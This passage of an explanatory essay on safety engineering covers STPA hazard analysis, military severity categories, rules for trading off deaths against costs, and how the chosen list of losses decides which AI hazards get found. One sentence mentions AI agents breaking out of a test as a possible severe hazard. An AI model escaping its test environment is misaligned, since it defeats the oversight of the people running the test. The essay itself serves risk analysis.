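This ranking often leaves many hazards tied. Six of the Handbook's eight example hazards can lead to death or injury, so all six rank first. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, has the same problem. It lists seven hazards for an imagined military helicopter, and six of them can lead to loss of life. To rank those six, analysts also need to know how bad each outcome could be and how easily it could happen.

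### Severity categories in the military standard

The Department of Defense grades outcomes by severity in MIL-STD-882E. The 2012 edition is still in force, with amendments incorporated in the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The 2012 text has four severity categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of the conditions listed for it.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
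|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
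| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Less than $100,000 |

Analysts combine a hazard's severity category with one of six probability levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated", to get a risk level. The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. At equal probability, a hazard that could kill a mechanic and a hazard that could destroy a $10 million radar get the same risk level.

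The top category has no upper limit, so it includes both a crash that kills one person and a crash that kills 300. The table therefore doesn't set the value of a death at exactly $10 million. But it is based on the assumption that officials can give a death and a $10 million loss the same priority without asking who suffers them.

The money thresholds can also change while the injury levels stay the same. In the 2000 edition, the top category started at $1 million, so a $5 million loss ranked with a death. Under the new edition, it ranks with a permanent partial disability. Gregorian and Yoo say their severity table follows MIL-STD-882E, but they start the top category at $1 million, apparently because they took the figure from the older edition. They also add failed missions and lost information to the table, so "loss of very important critical information" has the same severity as a death.

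### Three rules for choosing between designs

Suppose the operator of a fleet of driverless delivery vans has to choose between two designs for the driving software. Design A brakes more readily than design B, and the extra braking makes deliveries late and damages goods.

| | Expected deaths a year | Other losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.001 | $2 million |
| Design B | 0.002 | $0.5 million |

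An expected 0.001 deaths a year means one death in 1,000 years on average.

Under *strict priority*, the operator compares the designs on the most important loss and considers the next loss only if the designs tie. If loss of life ranks first, the operator chooses A. It would make the same choice even if A cost $2 billion a year, or if the difference in expected deaths were a thousand times smaller. Exact ties are rare, so the losses further down the list hardly ever affect the choice.

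If the operator treats small differences in expected deaths as ties, its preferences may form a cycle. Suppose it ignores any difference below 0.001 deaths a year and chooses the cheaper design in a tie. Design X has 0.0010 expected deaths a year and costs $3 million, Y has 0.0016 and costs $2 million, and Z has 0.0022 and costs $1 million. The operator prefers Y to X and Z to Y because each pair is tied on deaths and it picks the cheaper design. But X and Z differ by 0.0012, which is too large to ignore, so it prefers X to Z because X has fewer expected deaths.

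*A weighted sum* puts every loss on one scale. The analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds the results:

expected loss = Σ (probability × severity)

At $10 million per death, the designs compare as follows:

- A: 0.001 × $10 million + $2 million = $2.01 million
- B: 0.002 × $10 million + $0.5 million = $0.52 million

The operator now chooses B. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. This figure reflects what people would pay to avoid a small risk, not the price of a particular person's life. US agencies use figures of roughly this size when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules.

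The break-even value *v* is the value per death at which the two sums are equal:

0.001*v* + $2 million = 0.002*v* + $0.5 million

This gives *v* = $1.5 billion. Design B costs $1.5 million less each year, so over 1,000 years it would save $1.5 billion and lead to one more death on average. A defender of the sum could add that spending this money on road crossings would prevent many more deaths. That is a good argument if the operator will spend the money that way, but not if it will pay the money to its shareholders.

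*Fixed limits* set a maximum for each loss, and a design has to stay below all of them. The result depends on the limits:

| Limit on expected deaths a year | Limit on other losses a year | Designs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | $3 million | A |
| 0.005 | $1 million | B |
| 0.005 | $3 million | Both |
| 0.0015 | $1 million | Neither |

If both designs pass, the operator needs another rule to choose between them. If neither passes, the engineers have to find a better design. The main advantage of fixed limits is that they can rule out every design, whereas strict priority and the weighted sum always pick one, even when the stakeholders should reject them all. The drawback is that fixed limits provide no incentive to do better than they require. With a limit of 0.005 deaths, an operator has no reason to go from 0.004 to 0.001.

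A sensible combination is to set limits on the most serious losses first, then use a weighted sum to choose among the designs that meet them. Somebody still has to justify the limits, which also involve a trade-off, because a limit of zero deaths would keep every van off the road.

### Objections to adding losses up

Some people deny that losses such as a death, a disclosed diagnosis and a ruined harvest belong on one scale. Suppose the cooperative offers a villager a choice between a quiet drone that films her garden and a noisy one that does not, and she cannot decide. If the two were equal in value to her, adding $10 to the quiet drone would make her choose it. If she still cannot decide, they were not equal, and neither was better. A weighted sum cannot represent her preferences, because on a single scale two options are either equal or one of them is better.

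The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway, and their choices imply a rate of exchange. An operator that picks design A gives up $1.5 million a year to avoid 0.001 deaths, as if it valued preventing a death at $1.5 billion or more. The operator may not have had any such figure in mind, and may simply believe it has a duty to choose the safer software. But the implied rates are useful for checking consistency. Suppose the same operator refuses to spend $15,000 a year on better headlights that would prevent 0.0015 of the 0.002 deaths expected each year with design B. The headlights would cost $10 million per death avoided. The operator could therefore prevent more deaths for less money by buying them and choosing B, so it has reason to reconsider its choices even if it doesn't believe that a life has a price.

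A sum also doesn't show who bears each loss. If the operator switches from A to B, it saves $1.5 million a year while pedestrians face twice the risk of death. In the weighted sum, the operator's savings offset the pedestrians' added risk. This would be easier to defend if the same people faced the risk and received the savings. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that "the appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without additional mitigation. This definition also doesn't mention the people who will be exposed to the risk.

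The people who supply the figures may also have an interest in the result. Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 people who work on risk for the US military, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. Interviewees said staff sometimes prepared risk briefings to "make the boss happy" and downgraded risks that would have angered a senior manager. Organisations working on the same project could mean different things by "low probability". A fixed limit on deaths gives some protection because the operator cannot offset extra deaths with savings elsewhere, but it works only if someone else sets the limit and checks the estimates.

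For new AI systems, the estimates themselves are poorly supported. Nobody can confirm a rate of 0.001 deaths a year by watching one small fleet, and the developer will replace the software long before enough time has passed. Data from the old version may not apply to the new one, because retraining can change how a network behaves in situations that nobody tested.

Estimates of failure rates have been badly wrong even for technology much simpler than AI. Gregorian and Yoo report that the two aircraft battery fires of 2013 occurred within 52,000 flight hours, which is about 385 times the manufacturer's predicted rate of one failure in 10 million hours. The true rate is uncertain with only two events, but the prediction was clearly far too low.

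An error of that size would change the choice of van. If the true number of deaths is *k* times the estimate for both designs, the weighted sums at $10 million per death are:

- A: $10,000*k* + $2 million
- B: $20,000*k* + $0.5 million

The sums are equal at *k* = 150. If both estimates were too low by a factor of 385, A would have the smaller expected loss, at $5.85 million against $8.2 million.

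Strict priority would give the same answer as before, because multiplying both estimates by the same number doesn't change their order. But it is very sensitive to errors that affect only one design. If the true figure for A were slightly more than twice the estimate, and the estimate for B were right, strict priority would pick the wrong design. Fixed limits on expected deaths also depend on the estimates. Limits on what the system does, such as a maximum speed near pedestrians, are easier to check.

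### Replacing probability with mitigation effectiveness

Gregorian and Yoo propose rating how well designers have controlled a hazard instead of estimating its probability. Their STPA-informed risk matrix keeps the military standard's severity categories but replaces the probability levels with a score for "mitigation effectiveness".

A design change that makes the problem less likely scores 3, a way to detect and respond to it scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. Each kind of measure counts once, so two design changes still score 3. If the measures eliminate the problem, the problem gets no number. Otherwise, the analyst adds up the scores and uses the total to find the row of the matrix.

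| Total score | Measures in place | Matching probability level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Frequent |
| 1 | Training or procedures | Probable |
| 2–3 | Detection, with or without training, or a design change alone | Occasional |
| 4–5 | A design change with either training or detection | Remote |
| 6 | All three | Improbable |

The analyst also rates how severe the outcome would be with each measure in place, averages these ratings and rounds down, towards the more severe category. In one scenario for the imagined helicopter, the pilot loses control because he is wrong about the state of the flight controls. Gregorian and Yoo propose an alerting system, an emergency response system and better training. These score 2, 2 and 1, but the two systems are of the same kind, so the total is 3. The severity ratings are 4, 3 and 2, which average 3, or "marginal".

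The method has an advantage early in a project, when no operating data exist. Engineers can see which hazards depend on training alone, and they cannot dismiss a hazard by claiming it will almost never occur. Analysts can plot scenarios individually or group them under narrower hazards. Grouping keeps the matrix readable when there are many scenarios, as in the helicopter study, which found 67 in a single control loop.

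But the last column of the table brings probability back by matching scores to probability levels. Gregorian and Yoo would prefer to use the score by itself, but they include the match so that the matrix complies with the military standard. Nothing in the score justifies the match, because the score depends only on what kinds of measures are taken, even though Gregorian and Yoo say that the quality of the measures matters more than their number. Suppose developers retrain the AI medical assistant so that it stops recommending children's doses without knowing the child's weight, add a program that detects such answers and passes them to a nurse, and train the nurses. These measures score 6 in total, so the hazard counts as "improbable". It would get the same score if the retraining removed only a tenth of the dangerous answers and the detector missed half of the rest.

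The severity rating can also get worse when designers add protection. Gregorian and Yoo describe a mountain path above a cliff. A guard rail makes a fall less likely but no less deadly, so its severity rating is 1. A safety net makes a fall harmless, so its rating is 4, or "negligible". If the path has both, the two ratings average 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or "critical". Both are design changes, so adding the rail to the net doesn't raise the effectiveness score either, and the path gets a worse rating even though it is safer.

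Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge some of these weaknesses. They chose evenly spaced scores for simplicity, and say that nobody knows how much more effective one kind of measure is than another. They also expect some people to manipulate the scores, and recommend that the people who rate effectiveness not be the ones who rate severity. Their published matrix assumes that designers apply every recommended measure, which Gregorian and Yoo consider unlikely in a real project.

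The matrix therefore helps engineers decide what to work on, but it doesn't solve the problem of weak probabilities. The van operator could not use it to choose between designs A and B. If both have the same kinds of protection, they get the same score, even though B is expected to kill twice as many people.

### Cut-offs in AI developers' frameworks

A developer can avoid part of the ranking by considering only losses above a certain size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which guides how the company tests and safeguards its most capable models, covers only "severe harm". OpenAI's definition, which dates from April 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In a May 2026 document on how its practices align with new laws, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its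 approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives about $20 million per person in the California law and roughly $100 million in OpenAI's definition. These ratios are not exchange rates, and OpenAI's figures are only orders of magnitude, but economic damage must be larger relative to deaths to count as severe under OpenAI's definition.

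Severity is also only one of five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a model's capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger could therefore meet the definition of severe and still fall outside the framework, for instance because nobody knows how to measure it.

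OpenAI set the high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The concern is reasonable, because a company hears about small losses every day through complaints and lawsuits but gets no such warnings about a catastrophe that has never happened. A team responsible for both could easily spend all its time on the complaints.

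Whether a framework for severe harm covers a hazard depends on the worst outcome the hazard could lead to. If AI agents can break out of a test, the worst outcome could be far more serious than what Hugging Face suffered, so the framework still covers this hazard. It leaves out a hazard if even the worst outcome falls below the bar, as with wrongful refusals of housing benefit or sexual images of a real person. OpenAI says that its wider safety work addresses many smaller harms, so it may still try to prevent these, but they don't count towards the thresholds in this framework.

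Small losses can also add up. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and its advice kills one in a million of them each year. That is 100 deaths a year, or 2,000 after 20 years. Unlike California's definition, OpenAI's doesn't require the deaths to occur in a single incident, but it doesn't give a period over which to count them.

Persuasion is an example of a loss that OpenAI dropped from its safety framework for reasons other than its size. According to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company decided to no longer assess models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI explained that such risks do not meet the framework's criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that society's need to respond to persuasive AI does not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. He points to the first version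 of the framework, which rated persuasion "critical" once a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

A model that could do that would surely be able to cause severe harm. Excluding it is easier to justify under the other criteria, since public opinion often changes gradually and in ways that are hard to trace to one model. But that concerns how the harm comes about and how easily people can measure it, not how bad it would be. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its terms of use and by monitoring how people use its models. Monitoring can detect manipulation only after release, when some people may already have suffered the loss.

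## How the list of losses decides what the analysis finds

Every hazard in STPA must trace back to a listed loss. Leveson and Thomas write the links in brackets after each hazard, as in "Satellite is unable to collect scientific data [L-4]", where L-4 is a failed mission. If a state leads only to outcomes that nobody listed, the analyst has no reason to record it as a hazard.

### Traceability as a filter

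Let *L* be the set of listed losses. For a state *h* that the system could enter, let *T(h)* be the set of all losses it can lead to in some worst-case environment, whether or not anyone has listed them. The state can enter the analysis only if the two sets share a member:

*T(h)* ∩ *L* ≠ ∅

A hazard is included only if it can lead to at least one loss on the list, and the brackets show which losses those are. Adding a loss can therefore add hazards but never remove any. Deleting a loss removes only the hazards that lead to no other loss on the list.

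Deleting "loss of mission" from the STPA Handbook's example losses would remove two of its eight example hazards, the satellite that collects no data and the surveillance drone that does not finish its mission. Deleting "loss of life or injury to people" would remove none, because all six hazards that can kill people can also damage a vehicle or end a mission. The number of hazards that disappear is therefore a poor measure of how much a loss matters. Deleting the loss of life would still change the losses listed in brackets after those six hazards. An aircraft too close to other objects on the ground would be listed as a danger only to the aircraft and to customer satisfaction, and designers might protect against it only as much as those losses warrant.

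Analysts can also check the links by starting from each loss and looking for the hazards that lead to it. None of the eight hazards leads to "loss of sensitive information", although it is on the Handbook's list. That doesn't matter in a set of examples, but in a real analysis it would mean that nobody had looked for the hazards behind a listed loss.

In a later example in the Handbook, one hazard depends entirely on optional losses. Leveson and Thomas start with two losses for an airliner, death or serious injury and unacceptable damage. They add that stakeholders might include the cost of delays and reduced sales from a damaged reputation. The hazard "aircraft unable to take off when scheduled" traces only to these two additions. Without them, both the hazard and the constraint on punctual departure would disappear. The links also need checking, because the Handbook traces this constraint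 to hazard H6, which is just "etc.", when it should trace to H5.

### The drone with five losses and with two

The farm cooperative's stakeholders listed five losses for the crop-spraying drone: death, injury or poisoning (L-1), damage to the drone, buildings or vehicles (L-2), harm to water, wildlife or soil (L-3), diseased crop not treated in time (L-4), and disclosure of images or yield records (L-5).

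Suppose a second team analyses the same drone but thinks of safety only as protecting people and property, so it lists just L-1 and L-2. The table shows which hazards each team can record and which losses it can link them to.

| Hazard | All five losses | L-1 and L-2 only |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: drone too close to people, buildings or vehicles | L-1, L-2 | L-1, L-2 |
| H-2: pesticide lands outside the field | L-1, L-3 | L-1 |
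| H-3: healthy crop sprayed | L-3 | Not recorded |
| H-4: diseased crop left untreated | L-4 | Not recorded |
| H-5: images or records open to outsiders | L-5 | Not recorded |

The short list keeps two of the five hazards. H-4 is nearly the same as L-4, but it occurs earlier, when the drone can still come back and treat the crop in time.

H-2 keeps the same wording, but it no longer protects the water. With both losses in the brackets, pesticide must stay out of the stream even where nobody lives or drinks from it. If only L-1 is listed, an engineer could reasonably ask to narrow the hazard to "pesticide lands where it can reach people". The cooperative could then satisfy the constraint by spraying when the wind blows away from the village and toward the emptiest stretch of the stream, where the pesticide would kill the fish. The second team's spill plan would also have the cooperative warn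 the villagers, but the team would have no reason to include the water authority or the beekeeper.

The result also depends on what the analysts know about *T(h)*. The table is correct only if healthy crop sprayed at the normal dose is safe to eat. If the residue could poison someone, H-3 could also lead to L-1, and the second team should record H-3. A team can therefore miss a hazard because it left out a loss or because it did not realise the hazard could lead to a loss it had listed.

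### The command to release spray

The drone's software gives the command "release spray" when its image-recognition model detects disease. An analyst with all five losses might find these unsafe control actions:

| "Release spray" is unsafe when the software | All five losses | L-1 and L-2 only |
|---|---|---|
| does not give it over diseased crop | H-4 | Not recorded |
| gives it over healthy crop | H-3 | Not recorded |
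| gives it outside the field | H-2 | H-2 |
| stops it too soon, with part of a diseased patch still unsprayed | H-4 | Not recorded |
| stops it too late, after the drone has crossed the edge of the field | H-2 | H-2 |

Only the third and fifth cases remain under the short list, and both concern the drone's position. When the second team looks for causes in step four, it will study errors in satellite positioning, an outdated map of the field, or a valve that closes slowly. It has no reason to ask why the model might overlook disease on the lower leaves or mistake dry soil for blight.

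The analysis therefore leaves out the model's errors inside the field, although recognising disease is its main function. Misidentification could still come up if the drone strayed over a garden and the model mistook a villager's roses for diseased wheat. But the remedy would be to block spraying outside the field whatever the model detects, so nobody would need to find out how often it is wrong.

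### From a missing hazard to the safety case

Later engineering work builds on the hazard analysis. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes the usual order. Engineers identify hazards, assess the risks and develop safeguards. They then write safety requirements, design the system to meet them, and test whether it does. If engineers miss a hazard at the start, no requirement covers it, so no test has to check for it.

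For the first team, H-3 and H-4 lead to constraints on how much healthy crop the drone may spray and how much diseased crop it may miss. To test these constraints, the team needs photographs that an expert has labelled as healthy or diseased, taken in different weather and at different growth stages. The second team needs no plant photographs to test the drone's position and its valve.

This gap matters more for machine learning than for most software. The National Academies say that methods for mathematically proving properties of software do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers must rely on testing. They also warn that a model can learn to rely on something irrelevant, as when a system that told bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears. The drone's model might similarly learn to recognise the wet corner of a field where disease was common in the training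 photographs. Engineers would find this error only by testing how the model tells sick plants from healthy ones.

In *On the role of loss-driven systems analysis in assessing AI ethics*, Cody, Freeman and Beling (2024) propose turning the results of an STPA-based analysis into testable requirements for AI ethics. Like the analysis itself, tests of those requirements could cover only the losses the analysts started with.

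The last step is often a safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. Suppose both teams claim that the drone's design controls every identified hazard. The second team can support this claim with less evidence because it identified fewer hazards. A reviewer who traced the links from test to constraint to hazard to loss would find no missing links.

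Checking traceability links therefore cannot reveal an omitted loss, because the check only covers items already in the analysis. The main claim should name the losses it covers so that readers can notice what is missing. For example, if the claim is "the drone's design controls every identified hazard that could kill, injure or poison people, or damage property", a beekeeper could see that it does not mention bees.

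### Two settings for the same model

Suppose the cooperative can run the model at two settings. At setting A the drone sprays on weak signs of disease, and at setting B it sprays only on stronger ones. The cooperative tries both on 1,000 patches of crop, 100 of which are diseased.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patches sprayed | 95 | 70 |
| Diseased patches missed (H-4) | 5 | 30 |
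| Healthy patches sprayed (H-3) | 90 | 9 |
| Patches handled correctly | 905 | 961 |

Barrett and colleagues note that AI systems can work exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. The model here can do the same, and each setting leads to a different hazard.

Neither kind of error counts as a loss on the short list. The only relevant difference is that A sprays 185 patches and B sprays 79, so A gives pesticide more chances to drift over the edge of the field. The second team would therefore choose B as safer, even though B leaves six times as many diseased patches untreated.

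With all five losses, the answer depends on the weight of L-3 against L-4. Let *w*₃ be the harm from spraying one healthy patch and *w*₄ the harm from missing one diseased patch. The totals are:

- A: 90*w*₃ + 5*w*₄
- B: 9*w*₃ + 30*w*₄

Setting A treats 25 more diseased patches than B and sprays 81 more healthy ones. A is better if 25*w*₄ is greater than 81*w*₃, that is, if missing a diseased patch is more than 3.24 times as bad as spraying a healthy one. Developers who choose by accuracy alone pick B, because accuracy counts every error equally. In doing so they set the ratio at 1, probably without asking the beekeeper or the members whose harvest is at risk.

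Fixed weights are a simplification, because disease can spread from a missed patch to its neighbours, and a stream may tolerate the pesticide from nine patches but not from 90. The sum also leaves out any harm from pesticide on diseased patches, which the drone has to spray. If every sprayed patch did the same harm to soil and water, the sum would include 106 extra sprayed patches for A instead of 81, and the break-even ratio would rise to 4.24.

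The full list also gives the engineers a reason to look for a better design. If B is just a stricter threshold on the same model, the two settings classify 106 patches differently, 25 of them diseased. The drone could fly lower over those patches and take a second photograph. The National Academies suggest something similar for vehicles, which should slow down and move closer if the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. If the second photograph always gave the right answer, the drone would miss only five diseased patches and spray only nine healthy ones. In practice it would do somewhat worse, and flying lower could bring the drone closer to field workers, which is H-1.

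### Fourteen losses in three AI systems

Published case studies suggest that the choice of losses would matter as much for real AI systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to the sepsis warning system, the insulin system and the storyboard image generators. They drew three boundaries for each system, covering stages such as data preparation, model development and use, which gave nine control structures. They checked their findings against the literature and with experts, then wrote a step-by-step guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft.

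The three analyses start from 14 losses, of which two are safety-critical, seven are performance-related and five are sociotechnical. An analyst who accepted only safety-critical losses would have nothing to analyse in the storyboard case, because none of its six losses is safety-critical.

The two medical cases would change less. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that hazards leading to safety-critical losses overlapped with those leading to performance-related ones. A sepsis model that falls short of its accuracy requirements can lead to an infant's death, so the analysis would still include this hazard even if nobody had listed lost time or reputation as losses. It would also still include some mistakes made long before the system reaches a hospital. For example, the data team might choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The system is supposed to warn doctors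 before they suspect sepsis, so it could do well in tests and still warn too late to help.

One storyboard hazard, "the video disseminates false and harmful information", traces only to loss of quality and loss of reputation. The list includes no loss to the people the video misleads, just as it includes none to the people depicted in the images. If the listed stakeholders decided that reputation and quality were outside the scope of a safety analysis, the analysis would no longer cover the danger to viewers.

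Rismani, Dobbe and Moon conclude that STPA applies to AI systems with a few adaptations, and that it helps analysts consider social factors and trace harms to people who can prevent them. This is mostly their assessment of their own work. No group used a different method or started with a different list, so the study cannot show how many hazards PHASE adds. They acknowledge that analysts' values affect the result and that the method needs expertise and time. They also warn that someone could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design or give outsiders false assurance.

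### One hundred and forty-five losses for a trail finder

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried a long list of losses instead of a short one. They argue that developers should analyse the hazards of any product that uses machine learning, even one that looks harmless. Language models could make this practical by doing much of the listing. Their example is a chatbot that recommends walking trails, modelled on an existing assistant inside ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help with each step of a modified STPA.

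The analysis grew quickly and then shrank:

- 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails
- 145 losses, or about seven per stakeholder
- 1,159 hazards, or eight per loss
- 50 hazards after the model merged similar ones under human supervision
- three hazards for which the researchers explored controllers (safeguards or people that could prevent the hazard or limit its effects).

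Identifying hazards for all 145 losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without a systematic analysis. One was that the chatbot recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". An analysis that listed only death or injury as a loss would cover the hazardous conditions but not the sensitive areas.

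The later steps were useful too. Hong and colleagues had planned a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. When they examined how this could go wrong, they realised that nothing in the plan ensured the operator would look at it or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They added automated alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

But many of the entries would fail the tests for losses and hazards described earlier. One loss is "inaccuracy of information", which few people would mind if it had no consequences. One hazard is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing tool rather than a dangerous state. Loosely worded losses such as "lack of personalization" or "increased costs" also exclude less from the analysis, because nearly any product shortcoming can lead to them.

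Of the four hazards printed in the paper, Hong and colleagues took three further: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent or see their data. They did not pursue the dangerous trails, the only one of the four that could obviously kill someone. They may have wanted to illustrate everyday problems, so their choice doesn't show which hazards they considered most important, but it does show that finding a hazard doesn't guarantee anyone will work on it.

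This position paper has a single worked example. Hong and colleagues did not compare the results with those of human analysts or check how many of the 50 hazards occurred in the real product. They describe the language model as a support tool and warn against relying on it too much, since developers still have to judge which suggestions matter.

### A missing experiment

The filter follows from STPA's rules, but how strictly analysts apply it needs to be tested by experiment. A member of the second team might know about bees and insist on including them even if the list omits them. Researchers could give several teams the same system and method but different lists of losses, then compare the hazards they find. A search found no such study, although one may exist.

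The closest experiments varied something other than the list of losses. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with fault tree analysis and FMEA, with 21 students as participants. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) studied a British defence project in which two suppliers were competing for the same contract. They wanted to measure how effective the hazard identification was, not how it depended on the losses.

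A proper test would also need several teams with identical lists, because two analysts can disagree even when they start from the same losses. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines repeatability as whether different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. It leaves a study of repeatability to others, but observes that analysts' perspectives affect how they draw the control structure, which has a large effect on the outcome. If two teams with the full list differed from each other as much as they differed from a team with the short list, the list would matter less in practice than the rules suggest.

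### Repairing an incomplete list

STPA is iterative, which gives analysts chances to correct an incomplete list. Leveson and Thomas warn that if an analyst finds an important unsafe control action that relates to none of the hazards, "you could be missing a hazard". They advise adding a hazard or revising the existing ones.

On the drone, the repair might go as follows:

1. An analyst with the short list considers what happens if the software does not release spray over diseased crop.
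2. She thinks this matters, but it leads to neither H-1 nor H-2.
3. She adds H-4, "diseased crop left untreated".
4. H-4 needs a loss in its brackets, and neither L-1 nor L-2 fits.
5. She asks the stakeholders whether they would find an untreated crop unacceptable, and they add L-4.

The second item is the weak point, because the analyst can see that the case matters only by caring about something not on the list. That is easy for L-4, because everyone knows why the cooperative bought the drone. It is harder for L-3, because spraying some healthy plants may look like a harmless waste of pesticide to someone who has not spoken to the beekeeper. An analyst could also stop at the fourth item, decide that H-4 has no place in a safety analysis, and delete it.

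Analysts are least likely to repair L-5 this way, because the drone's photographs could leak without any command, as could the hospital's nightly copy of its records. No unsafe control action would therefore prompt the repair.

People who did not help write the list can still contribute at this stage by working on the system map, as the outsiders did in the study by de Troya and colleagues. A villager who saw "photographs" on a map of the drone system might well ask who could look at them. The cooperative would have to reopen step one in response to her question, not just correct the map.

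Late repairs also cost more. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 report on aircraft procurement by Frola and Miller, who claimed that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions are made at the concept stage. The figure is old and may not hold for software that developers update every week. The cooperative could change the model's threshold in an afternoon, but if preventing L-3 required a different spray nozzle or a better camera, it might have to replace the drone. If nobody notices the omission until the bees die, the repair will be too late to prevent that loss.

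### Standard lists and long lists

A team that started with a standard list of losses would be less likely to forget a common danger such as a collision. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* offers a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems, based on two case studies. But a list meant for mobile machines in general would probably not mention bees or late treatment of crop disease. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that the losses and hazards in their cases did not generalise across systems, because they depended heavily on where and how people used the technology. A standard list is therefore most useful as a check after stakeholders have written their own, since they may assume it is complete if they read it first.

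The objection to long lists is that they leave too little effort for each item. Hong and colleagues experienced this, and write that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable and feel like a bureaucratic exercise. An engineer who has to review 1,159 hazards may give each one only a few seconds, and could easily miss the one that kills somebody. In that case, a team with two losses and two well-studied hazards might prevent more harm than a team with 145 losses.

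This is a good reason to keep the list manageable, but not to leave out losses that stakeholders care about. The drone's three extra losses added three hazards, bringing the total to five, still below the seven to ten at which Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards. They recommend starting with broad hazards and dividing them later if necessary, partly because gaps are harder to see in a long list.

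If time is still short, analysts can keep every loss on the list and postpone some of the work. Mylius lists six losses but follows up only one, the loss of intellectual property, so readers can see that the other five still need work. If he had listed only intellectual property, the same analysis would have looked finished. The cooperative could study H-1 and H-2 before the first flight and mark the other three as open, as long as its safety case does not claim to cover them.
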